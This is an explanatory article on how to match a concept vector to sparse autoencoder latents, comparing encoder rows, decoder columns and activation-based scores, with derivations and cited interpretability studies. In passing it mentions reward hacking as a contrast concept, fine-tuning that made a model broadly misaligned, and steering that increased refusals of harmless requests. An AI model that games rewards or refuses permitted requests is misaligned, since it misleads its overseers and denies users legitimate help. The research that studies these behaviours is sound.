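# Encoder rows, decoder columns or activations: how to match a concept vector to sparse autoencoder latents

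## Sparse autoencoders, concept vectors and the matching problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few components, called latents, drawn from a set that can number in the thousands or even millions. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. A researcher often starts with a concept, such as deception or text in French, and a direction in the larger network's internal space that represents it, then looks for the corresponding latent. There are several ways to find a match, and they can select different latents.

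### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. The model's design fixes $d$. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, $d$ is 768, so each activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions.

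Most work on SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each feature (a property the model tracks) as a direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

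Models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because most features are absent from most text, and because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for exponentially more than $d$ directions if they need only be nearly perpendicular (Bal, 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). As a result, a single coordinate of the activation (a single neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting neurons one at a time has little success. An SAE is meant to recover the separate directions.

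### Inside an SAE

An SAE with $m$ latents consists of two matrices, two bias vectors and one nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into $m$ numbers $z$. The second is the decoder, which builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$ from $z$. Usually $m$ is much larger than $d$. *Creating Custom SAE Architectures*, a guide in the documentation of the SAELens code library, includes an example SAE with 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations.

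Written out for a single latent $j$, the equations contain two separate vectors of length $d$:

$$p_j = e_j \cdot x + b_j, \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

The encoder row $e_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Its dot product with the activation, plus a bias, gives the pre-activation $p_j$, and $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations into the latent activations $z_j$. A latent fires when $z_j$ is above zero, which on most inputs it is not. The decoder column $d_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the vector that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires. (Some papers subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding. That only shifts the encoder's bias.)

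Three choices of $\sigma$ are common. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes pre-activations below it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest, so a latent with a large pre-activation can still be inactive if $k$ others are larger. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, while TopK fixes it. In their usual forms, all three produce only zero or positive activations.

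Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. $S(z)$ is either the sum of the latent activations (the $L_1$ penalty) or the number of latents that fire (the $L_0$ penalty). A TopK SAE doesn't need the second term, since $k$ already caps the number of active latents. Many implementations add another term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

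No term in this loss compares $e_j$ with $d_j$, and there is a good reason for them to differ. Suppose two features lie in a plane, one along $(1, 0)$ and the other along $(0.6, 0.8)$. To rebuild the first feature correctly, its latent needs the decoder column $(1, 0)$. But if the encoder row were also $(1, 0)$, the latent would respond to the second feature too, with a dot product of 0.6. The encoder row $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this because its dot product is 1 with the first feature and 0 with the second. This row points about 37 degrees away from the decoder column. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly describes decoder weights as encoding a latent's contribution to the reconstruction, and encoder weights as extracting its strength with as little interference as possible. The exception is an SAE with tied weights, where the two vectors are identical because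 the encoder is the decoder transposed.

Many papers call a latent a "feature", and some call its decoder column an "atom", a term from the older field of dictionary learning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "latent" for the SAE's hidden unit and "feature" for what the unit may or may not capture. The distinction matters here because it is disputed whether a given latent captures a given feature.

Papers and code store the encoder and decoder matrices in either orientation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write $W_{\text{enc}}$ with one row per latent, as in the equations above, while Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it with one column per latent. In SAELens each latent is a row of the decoder matrix, and the code documentation on docs.rs lists the same layout for the files of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's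 public collection of SAEs. An encoder row in one paper may therefore be a column in a downloaded file. It is safer to identify the vectors by function, where $e_j$ is the vector that multiplies the input activation and $d_j$ is the vector that the latent adds to the output.

### Where a concept vector comes from

A concept vector $v$ is a direction for a named concept that a researcher obtains outside the SAE, usually from labelled text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses several such data sets. For the concept "high stakes", a request for help designing a park that everyone will love is labelled 0, and a request for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail is labelled 1. The researcher runs a thousand or more texts of each kind through the model and records the activations at one layer. Since there is one activation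 per token, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to use. Common choices are the last token alone or an average over all of them.

The simplest recipe from there is the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x,$$

where $P$ holds the activations for texts with the concept and $N$ those for texts without it. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. Careful data sets exploit this. In Bajwa and Poesio's pairs for deception, both texts contain the same unfinished statement of fact, for instance about the reclassification of Pluto, and the only difference is whether the opening instructions describe the assistant as honest or as deceptive.

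The other common recipe is to train a probe, a linear classifier that detects the concept from activations. Logistic regression models the probability that the concept is present as

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

and searches for the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ that best predict the labels. The weight vector $w$, which stands perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, then serves as $v$. One technical trap deserves a mention. Researchers often rescale each coordinate of the activations to unit variance before they fit the probe, and the resulting weights belong to the rescaled space. They have to divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does, before they compare the probe with anything in the original space, SAE weights included.

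The two methods do not always give similar vectors. A difference in means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas a probe also depends on how the activations scatter around them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) measured an average absolute cosine of 0.069 between the two directions, so they were almost perpendicular, although each separated the classes well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference in means a pattern.

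### Cosine similarity and the nearest match

The usual measure of how well two directions agree is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{v \cdot u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths don't affect it, which is useful because a concept vector's length depends on incidental details of the method that produced it.

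The nearest match of $v$ is the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. Bal reports that the standard practice is to ignore the sign and take the latent with the largest $|\cos(v, d_j)|$, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. But latents only activate positively, so a latent with a cosine similarity of −0.95 may respond to the opposite of the concept. An early version of Bal's code always pushed the matched latent in the positive direction, and it measured an effect of exactly zero in a test case where the match was negative. Later versions record the sign separately.

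A concept vector also always has a nearest latent, even when the match is poor. If $v$ and all 16,384 latents of the GPT-2 example were random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical cosine would be about 0.04 in absolute value, and the largest of the 16,384 would be roughly 0.14. Real SAE latents are not random, but this baseline is a reason to report the cosine along with the nearest latent. Because researchers find the nearest match for each concept separately, the same latent can be the nearest match for several concepts. In GPT-2 small, Bal found a handful of latents that were each the nearest match for many unrelated concepts.

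### Three things to compare

Cosine similarity needs two vectors, and every latent offers two candidates to set beside $v$.

One option is to compare the concept vector $v$ with each latent's encoder row $e_j$, using $\cos(v, e_j)$. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained 26 logistic-regression probes, one for each possible first letter of a token. For each probe, they chose the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with it. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out.

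Another is $\cos(v, d_j)$, the similarity to the decoder column. Bal describes it as the field's dominant measure for claiming that an SAE has "recovered" a known direction.

The remaining option uses the latents' activations rather than their weights. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model and the SAE, records $z_j$ for every latent, and picks the latent whose activations agree best with the labels. This method doesn't use the vector $v$ itself, only the labels used to make it or similar ones. Labels normally apply to whole texts while latents fire on single tokens, so the researcher needs a rule for combining activations across tokens, such as counting a latent as active on a text if it fires on any token in it.

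There are several ways to score the agreement. Some researchers compare a latent's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Klotz and colleagues, who work with SAEs for image models, reduce each latent to on or off and use the $F_1$ score. It combines two quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

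Here $TP$ (true positives) is the number of texts that have the concept and on which the latent fires, $FP$ (false positives) is the number that lack the concept but on which the latent fires, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number that have the concept but on which the latent does not fire. If 100 of 200 texts are in French, and a latent fires on 80 texts, 60 of them French, then its precision for French is 60/80, or 0.75, its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its $F_1$ is 0.67. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and tended to have low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Bal's "fired fraction", the share of inputs containing the concept on which the matched latent fires, is the same as recall.

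These ways of matching sometimes agree, but they don't have to. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of comparing latents with one another. It proves that, even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder columns and never fire together, and two others can have perpendicular decoder columns and always fire in proportion. In the first case, for example, one latent could add a vector only in legal texts while the other adds the same vector everywhere else. One way trained SAEs develop such arrangements is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature's direction and the general latent stops firing on those cases.

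### What people want from a match

Some researchers want to use a latent as a detector, watching $z_j$ while the model runs and raising a flag when the latent fires, so they care about false alarms and misses. The concept vector is already a detector, since they can take its dot product with the activation and check whether the result is large, so a latent is often unnecessary. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 144 labelled training texts per concept, and found that the plain difference in means detected concepts better than SAE latents did.

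Others want a steering direction, a vector to add to the activations to shift the model's output towards the concept. The latent's effect on the activation then matters, while which inputs it fires on may hardly matter. Wu and colleagues score detection and steering separately, and Bajwa and Poesio found that the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the one that best steers it, even when no SAE is involved.

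A third group has a vector that detects or steers something and wants to know what it represents. The texts on which a matched latent fires may show, for example, that a supposed "deception" vector mostly tracks role-play. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that it is risky to feed $v$ directly into the encoder as though it were an activation. The encoder's biases suit whole activations rather than differences between them, and latents that cannot go negative cannot represent what $v$ points away from. Researchers who evaluate SAEs already trust $v$ and want to know whether the SAE has learned the concept.

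Suppose a researcher has a concept vector $v$, an SAE with 16,384 latents and perhaps a few hundred labelled texts, and must decide which latent to name after the concept. The options are the latent whose encoder row is closest to $v$, the one whose decoder column is closest to $v$, or the one that activates on the texts that express the concept.

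## The case for matching on decoder columns

An SAE reconstructs activations using only its decoder columns, so if a latent captures a feature, its column $d_j$ should be close to the vector the model adds to the activation when that feature is present. Researchers who match on decoder columns treat $d_j$ as the SAE's estimate of how the model represents the feature. A concept vector $v$ is often another estimate of the same representation, and the cosine similarity between $v$ and $d_j$ measures how well the two agree.

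### Two directions for every feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Neel Nanda replicated the work the same year and argued that every feature has two directions. The representation direction is what the feature adds to the activation. The detection direction is the one to project the activation onto to measure how strongly the feature is present. The two would be the same if all representation directions were perpendicular, because projecting onto a feature's own direction would then pick up nothing from the others. In superposition they are not all perpendicular, so the best detection direction leans away from neighbouring features. Nanda identified the decoder column with the representation direction and the encoder row with the detection direction, and found that they differed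 in practice, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.5.

In the earlier example of two features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a concept vector that points exactly along the first feature has a cosine of 1 with that feature's decoder column but only 0.8 with its encoder row. Moving the second feature elsewhere in the plane would change the best encoder row but not the right decoder column, because the encoder row depends on a feature's neighbours as well as on the feature itself.

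Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, took up Nanda's proposal. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and asked which latents in a larger SAE had a counterpart in a smaller one. For each latent, they looked for the latent in the other SAE whose decoder column had the highest cosine similarity to its own. One pair had a cosine of 0.99, and both latents fired strongly on the word "with". A latent for "make sure" had no close counterpart, and its nearest neighbour, at 0.35, was a latent for words like "suggest" and "report".

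To test whether the cosine was meaningful, Bussmann and Leask then inserted each of the 1,536 latents of one SAE into the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Of the 657 latents whose best cosine was 0.7 or lower, 628 reduced the error, so they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 increased it, mostly because the smaller SAE already contained that information and the reconstruction now included it twice. Decoder cosine therefore predicted the outcome well for dissimilar latents but only moderately for similar ones. Bussmann and Leask picked 0.7 after seeing roughly where the effect changed sign, and they call both the metric and the threshold somewhat arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the same value as its default. Both works compare decoder columns with each other, though, and the cosine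 between a concept vector and a decoder column is rarely close to 0.7.

### A theorem about recovering the dictionary

Nanda's argument is about what the decoder column is for. Whether training actually produces columns that point along the model's features is a separate matter, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, offer a theorem about it. They assume that every activation has the form

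$$x = Wa + \varepsilon,$$

where the columns $w_1, \dots, w_m$ of $W$ are the true feature directions, $a$ lists the features' strengths and has at most $k$ nonzero entries, and $\varepsilon$ is bounded noise. The theorem has four further conditions:

- Incoherence: no two true directions have an absolute cosine above some $\mu < 1$.
- Sparsity: $k < c/\mu$ for a fixed constant $c$.
- Separation: every nonzero strength is at least $\alpha$ in size.
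- The SAE uses ReLU.

Under these conditions, as the number of samples grows, any local optimum of the training objective satisfies

$$W_{\text{dec}} \approx W \Pi D,$$

where $\Pi$ is a permutation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. In other words, each decoder column points along a true feature direction, though the SAE may list the features in a different order and give the columns different lengths. Cosine similarity ignores both differences. If the theorem applied to real models, decoder cosine would be exactly the right thing to compute, and the theorem offers no such guarantee for encoder rows.

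It is doubtful that it does apply. The proof begins by detecting feature $j$ from the dot product $x \cdot w_j$, with $w_j$ scaled to length 1. When the feature is present, the absolute dot product is at least $\alpha - (k-1)\mu\alpha - \sigma$, where $\sigma$ bounds the noise. When it is absent, the dot product is at most $k\mu\alpha + \sigma$. A threshold can separate the two cases only if the first number is larger than the second, which requires

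$$(2k-1)\,\mu < 1 - \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

With 50 active features and no noise, $\mu$ would have to be below about 0.01. A model like GPT-2 small can't meet that condition if it represents 16,384 features. By the Welch bound, any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions include at least one pair with an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more, which limits $k$, the number of active features, to 14. But Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 SAEs have 35 to 44 active latents per token.

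Real features also come in related groups, which makes the problem worse. Bussmann and Leask noticed that the weekday latent in their smallest SAE was close to the mean of the latents for individual days in a much larger SAE. Directions related in this way have cosine similarities far above 0.01.

The proof also relies on assumptions that real activations and SAEs don't meet. Its bounds assume that every interfering feature has the minimum strength $\alpha$, so one strong feature can break them. It uses inputs on which a feature appears almost alone, but a "Canada" feature never appears without a "country" feature (the kind of hierarchy that leads to feature absorption). Finally, it shows that the true dictionary is the best decoder for an encoder fixed at an ideal detection rule. In training, the encoder and decoder learn together, and an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot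 in general implement that rule.

Zhang and colleagues checked incoherence and sparsity empirically and found both within the bounds they considered valid. But nobody can observe the true dictionary, so they ran the check on the SAE's learned columns. An SAE's learned features could fall within those bounds even if the model's true features do not, so the check cannot show whether the SAE found the true features. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that SAEs fail to find them.

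The weights themselves also provide some evidence. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained a 64-latent SAE on MNIST images of handwritten digits and displayed each encoder row as an image. Most rows looked like faint noise. Oursland concludes that "structure resides in the decoder", since the encoder only has to produce numbers that the decoder can turn back into the input. This is weak evidence for a claim about language models. The figure shows only encoder weights, so Oursland inferred the structure in the decoder, and about half of the latents were active on each image, which is not very sparse.

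*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about matching on decoder columns. It follows a 2,048-latent SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, through training. After pairing the initial columns with the final ones, it finds a cosine of 0.895 between the random initial decoder and the trained one. The firing patterns changed far more, with the matched cosine rising from 0.13 to 1.0 in the TopK version. A column with a cosine of 0.895 to its random starting point still points mostly in that random direction, and its cosine with a feature direction perpendicular to the starting point can be at most 0.45. Decoder columns in such an SAE may still carry the learned structure, but random directions dilute it heavily.

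### Speed and steering

Decoder matching takes very little compute. A researcher scales $v$ and the columns to length 1, then takes the dot product of $v$ with each column. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this takes about 12.6 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The researcher doesn't need to run any text through the model or the SAE. Labelled text may have been used to make $v$, but a researcher who has only the finished vector can still find a match. Bussmann and Leask chose decoder cosine partly because it takes little compute, after finding that it correlated well with similarity of firing for similar latents.

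Matching on decoder columns also involves fewer arbitrary choices than passing $v$ through the encoder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses both methods on a refusal vector. Before applying the encoder, it scales the vector up to the length of a typical activation, because the encoder's output depends on the length of its input. Cosine similarity with the decoder columns doesn't depend on length, so it requires no rescaling.

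The most direct advantage concerns steering. To steer with latent $j$, a researcher adds its decoder column to the activation:

$$x' = x + \beta\, d_j,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) treats decoder columns as the representations of latents for precisely this reason. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a refusal direction by averaging the decoder columns of selected latents. Zhang and colleagues did the same for reflection, the habit of reasoning models of rechecking earlier steps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model produced 90.5 reflection steps without intervention, 58.6 under the strongest suppression and 166.9 under the strongest amplification. They had chosen the latents by how active they were on labelled reasoning steps, so the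 experiment supports decoder columns as steering vectors without testing cosine as a way to find them.

Suppose $v$ is known to steer the model, and both $v$ and $d_j$ have length 1. Adding $d_j$ moves the activation by $\cos(v, d_j)$ along $v$ and by $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(v, d_j)}$ perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.9 the perpendicular movement is 0.44, and at 0.7 it is about as large as the movement along $v$. This perpendicular movement may strongly affect later layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between SAEs for image models trained from different random seeds, then tests whether the matched latents have similar effects on the model's output. Depending on the model and layer, 12%, 41% or 70% of matched pairs passed, while no pairs with a random decoder did. A close decoder direction therefore makes a similar effect much more likely,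 but confirming the effect still requires measuring it.

### Matches in recent papers

Researchers now routinely use decoder cosine to explain a vector obtained elsewhere. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applies it to persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The paper uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns latents for two models at once, to find what changed when fine-tuning on risky financial advice made Qwen-2.5-7B broadly misaligned. The latent most responsible for the misalignment also had the highest decoder cosine with the persona directions, at 0.171 for the toxic persona and 0.175 for the refusal persona.

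*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* starts from a refusal vector, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that separates questions the model declines to answer from questions it answers wrongly. It ranks the 32,768 latents of a public SAE by decoder cosine with this vector, by the encoder's response to it, and by the difference in activation between the two kinds of question. Latent 2191 is the only one in the top eight on all three lists. Its decoder column promotes the word "as", which is how this model begins most refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). The cosine between the column and the refusal vector is 0.16 or 0.25, depending on which questions were used to build the probe.

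In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a group of decoder columns, instead of a single one, to study why models refuse harmless requests more often when the user sounds distressed. They rank 16,384 latents by the absolute cosine between their decoder columns and a refusal probe's direction, keep the top 32, and project the probe's direction onto the span of those columns. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the projection raised refusals of benign requests by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the original probe direction and 0.5 for a random set of latents. On Qwen3-8B, the projection raised refusals by 5.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a random set. The 32 latents accounted for 30% of the shift along the refusal direction caused by emotional wording in Llama, and 59% in Qwen.

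### Are cosines of 0.2 worth anything?

A cosine of 0.17 looks like a failed match. Neither the persona latent nor latent 2191 would meet Bussmann and Leask's threshold for similarity to the vector it is supposed to explain.

However, these cosines are well above chance. In the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest cosine between a concept vector and 32,768 random directions would be about 0.09. The cosines expected by chance are even lower in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions.

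Low cosines are also what one should expect if $v$ combines several features. If $v$ is the sum of $n$ perpendicular columns of equal weight, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.33 for nine columns and 0.2 for twenty-five. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) finds concept vectors that behave like this. It trains an SAE on steering vectors and uses it to rebuild difference-in-means vectors, which it does with an average cosine of 0.96, but only by using 9 to 14 of the SAE's 16 latents. (An SAE with 16 latents is tiny, so a larger one might need a smaller share of them.)

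Noise in $v$ also limits how high a latent's cosine with it can be. Scherbakov and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from synthetic stories about a concept and its opposite. Two vectors for the same concept, each computed from 8 separate stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 with each other, although each could already tell new stories apart quite well. If the noise in the two vectors is independent, the cosine between each vector and the direction that unlimited data would give is roughly the square root of that, or 0.62 to 0.69. Even a latent that matched that direction exactly would not be expected to score higher. The cosine between the two vectors rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per side and to over 0.99 with 500, so collecting more text can remove most of this problem.

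The best reply to the objection is an intervention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* takes 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and adds latent 2191's decoder column to the activation just before the answer. At a sufficient dose, the most likely first word became a refusal opening for all 30. The column needed about half the dose that the probe's direction did. Steering with either vector turned only about a third of the full answers into refusals, since the model often began with "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. In the same paper, a vector trained purely to make refusal openings likely has a cosine of 0.64 with latent 2191's column and lies much further from the probe. So the low cosine seems to come largely from the probe, which is fitted to separate two classes and need not match the direction the model uses to write refusals.

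A decoder cosine that is low but above chance is good enough for a shortlist, which an intervention can then narrow down. I would not name a latent after a concept just because its column is nearest to that concept's vector. At a cosine of 0.25, the column accounts for about 6% of the squared length of $v$. Latent 14034, whose column promotes words like "sorry", was in the top twenty on all three refusal lists, but adding its column produced no apologies.

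### Latents that point the opposite way

Unsigned matching, which ranks latents by $|\cos(v, d_j)|$, is harder to defend. It scores a latent whose decoder column $d_j$ points away from the concept as highly as one whose column points equally strongly toward it. But latents only activate positively, so the first latent can never contribute $-d_j$.

The mistake is easy to make with difference-in-means vectors because both directions of each vector are meaningful. One of Scherbakov and colleagues' pairs contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, where an agent exploits the scoring system without doing the task. A latent with a cosine of −0.4 to that vector would probably relate to reward hacking, but unsigned matching would label it "genuine goal pursuit".

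Superposition can produce the same confusion without any contrast in the data. Bal notes that when two features must share one dimension in a toy model, training gives them exactly opposite directions, called an antipodal pair. A latent that represents one of them perfectly then has an unsigned cosine of 1 with both, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the SAE has recovered the other feature, on which the latent never fires.

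Keeping the sign fixes this problem, so it isn't an argument against decoder columns. The recovery theorem allows only positive rescaling, so it supports signed matching. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses the signed cosine for SAE decoder columns and drops the sign only for principal component analysis, whose directions have arbitrary signs. Dropping the sign is also harmless in Miao and colleagues' method, because the space spanned by a set of columns contains the negative of each one. A researcher who only wants to steer can subtract a column as easily as add it, provided they know which to do.

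## The case for matching on encoder rows

When a latent fires, and how strongly, depends on its encoder row $e_j$, its bias $b_j$ and the rule that turns pre-activations into latent activations. The decoder column has no effect. Replacing every decoder column in an SAE with random numbers would make the reconstructions useless, but each latent would still fire on the same tokens, and just as strongly. The claim that a latent detects deception is about when it fires, so $e_j$ is the vector to compare with $v$.

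Bal makes the same objection to decoder cosine, which measures the geometry of the reconstruction but not whether the latent ever fires. In the training run in *Feature Lottery?*, the cosine between matched decoder columns never fell below 0.984 from one checkpoint to the next, but the firing patterns changed almost completely over the whole run. Decoder columns are not used to compute latent activations, so the change in firing must have come from the encoder. The paper therefore identifies latents by their firing patterns and calls decoder matching uninformative in its setting.

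### Reading and writing

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as a pair of vectors, an encoder row $e_j$ that reads from the activation and a decoder column $d_j$ that writes to it. Either can be interpretable without the other, which they test using the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each input token with an embedding vector and scores each possible next token with an unembedding vector. The dot products of $e_j$ with the embeddings give a list of tokens that should make the latent fire, and the dot products of $d_j$ with the unembeddings give a list of tokens that the latent promotes.

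In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder and decoder lists are informative at different depths. In the first layers, many latents have an encoder list whose top tokens clearly belong together, but almost none have a coherent decoder list. The encoder lists lose their coherence within the first third of the model, while the decoder lists gradually become more coherent, and by the last layer more than half of the latents have a coherent one. Someone who looked only at decoder columns in the early layers would miss most of the latents that respond to particular words. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, the two lists follow similar patterns across the layers.

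A coherent encoder list is only a prediction about when a latent fires, and Liu and Deng point out that the usual causal test can't check that prediction. Setting a latent's activation to zero subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the reconstruction, so it tests what the latent writes. To test what it reads, a researcher has to run text through the model and see when the latent fires.

### Why the two vectors differ

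The earlier example of two features in a plane is a special case of a general result. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be feature directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, and let the activation be $x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2$. A latent that measures the first feature and ignores the second needs an encoder row with $e \cdot f_1 = 1$ and $e \cdot f_2 = 0$. In the plane of the two features, only one vector qualifies:

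$$e = \frac{f_1 - c\,f_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

The numerator has a dot product of $1 - c^2$ with $f_1$ and $c - c = 0$ with $f_2$, and its length is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. The cosine between the ideal encoder row and the feature it reads is therefore

$$\cos(e, f_1) = \frac{1 - c^2}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}} = \sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

The ideal decoder column is $f_1$, so this is also the cosine between the latent's encoder row and its decoder column. It is 0.8 when $c = 0.6$, as in the example, and 0.44 when $c = 0.9$.

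A bias can partly prevent the latent from firing on the second feature without changing the encoder row's direction. Suppose $c = 0.6$, both features always have strength 1, and they never appear together. The encoder row $2.5 f_1$ with a bias of −1.5 then gives an activation of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. But if the first feature appears at half strength, the pre-activation is −0.25 and the latent does not fire. If the second appears at double strength, the pre-activation is 1.5 and the latent fires on the wrong feature. The row that leans away from $f_2$ avoids both errors at any feature strength.

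Real features have many neighbours, and small overlaps add up. If $f_1$ has a cosine of $c$ with each of $n$ other features, and those are perpendicular to one another, the encoder row that responds to none of them has a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - nc^2}$ with $f_1$. With 75 neighbours at a cosine of 0.1 each, this is 0.5. When a model has more features than dimensions, usually no encoder row can respond to just one feature. Training can then only reduce the most damaging interference, and the bias and the selection rule have to handle the rest.

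Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder columns had encoder rows offset in a way that prevented crosstalk. Feature absorption can also make a latent's encoder row and decoder column diverge, even when the features are perpendicular. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* finds that tying the encoder to the decoder removes absorption in a simple case.

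### How far apart they are in trained SAEs

Nanda's median cosine of about 0.5 came from a one-layer model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar figure for a very different SAE, which has 9,216 latents and was trained on embeddings of machine-learning abstracts (one vector per abstract). The mean cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column was 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. The two were parallel at the start and diverged during training.

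In the same SAE, latents with a close neighbour tended to have a lower encoder–decoder cosine, as the derivation predicts, but the correlation was weak. That may be because the paper compared each latent only with its nearest neighbour, while the derivation suggests that the combined effect of many distant latents can matter more.

The mean varies across larger language models. For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found a mean of about 0.8 in most layers, falling to about 0.55 in the early ones. For Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was well below the Gemma values at every depth. The mean takes seconds to compute for any SAE and is worth computing before choosing a method, because it limits how much researchers can infer about the encoder from a decoder match.

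Suppose $v$ has a cosine of 0.9 with a latent's decoder column, which is an angle of 26 degrees. If the latent's encoder row and decoder column are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), the angle between $v$ and the encoder row can be anything from 34 to 86 degrees, so their cosine lies between 0.07 and 0.83. A latent can therefore match $v$ closely on its decoder column even though its encoder row barely responds to $v$. With an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.8, the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.98. These bounds are too wide to help much with the weak decoder matches that are common in practice. Even with an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.8, a decoder cosine of 0.2 allows an encoder cosine anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75.

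### What an encoder match measures

The dot product of a concept vector with an encoder row has an exact meaning when $v$ is a difference in means. Write $\bar{p}_j(P)$ for latent $j$'s average pre-activation on the texts with the concept, and $\bar{p}_j(N)$ for its average on the texts without it. Because the pre-activation is linear in $x$ and the bias is the same in both averages,

$$e_j \cdot v = \bar{p}_j(P) - \bar{p}_j(N).$$

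So the dot product is how much higher the latent's average pre-activation is on the texts with the concept than on the other set. A researcher can compute this difference from the vector and the weights alone, which is probably the best reason to use encoder rows. The decoder dot product $d_j \cdot v$ doesn't measure it unless the SAE has tied weights.

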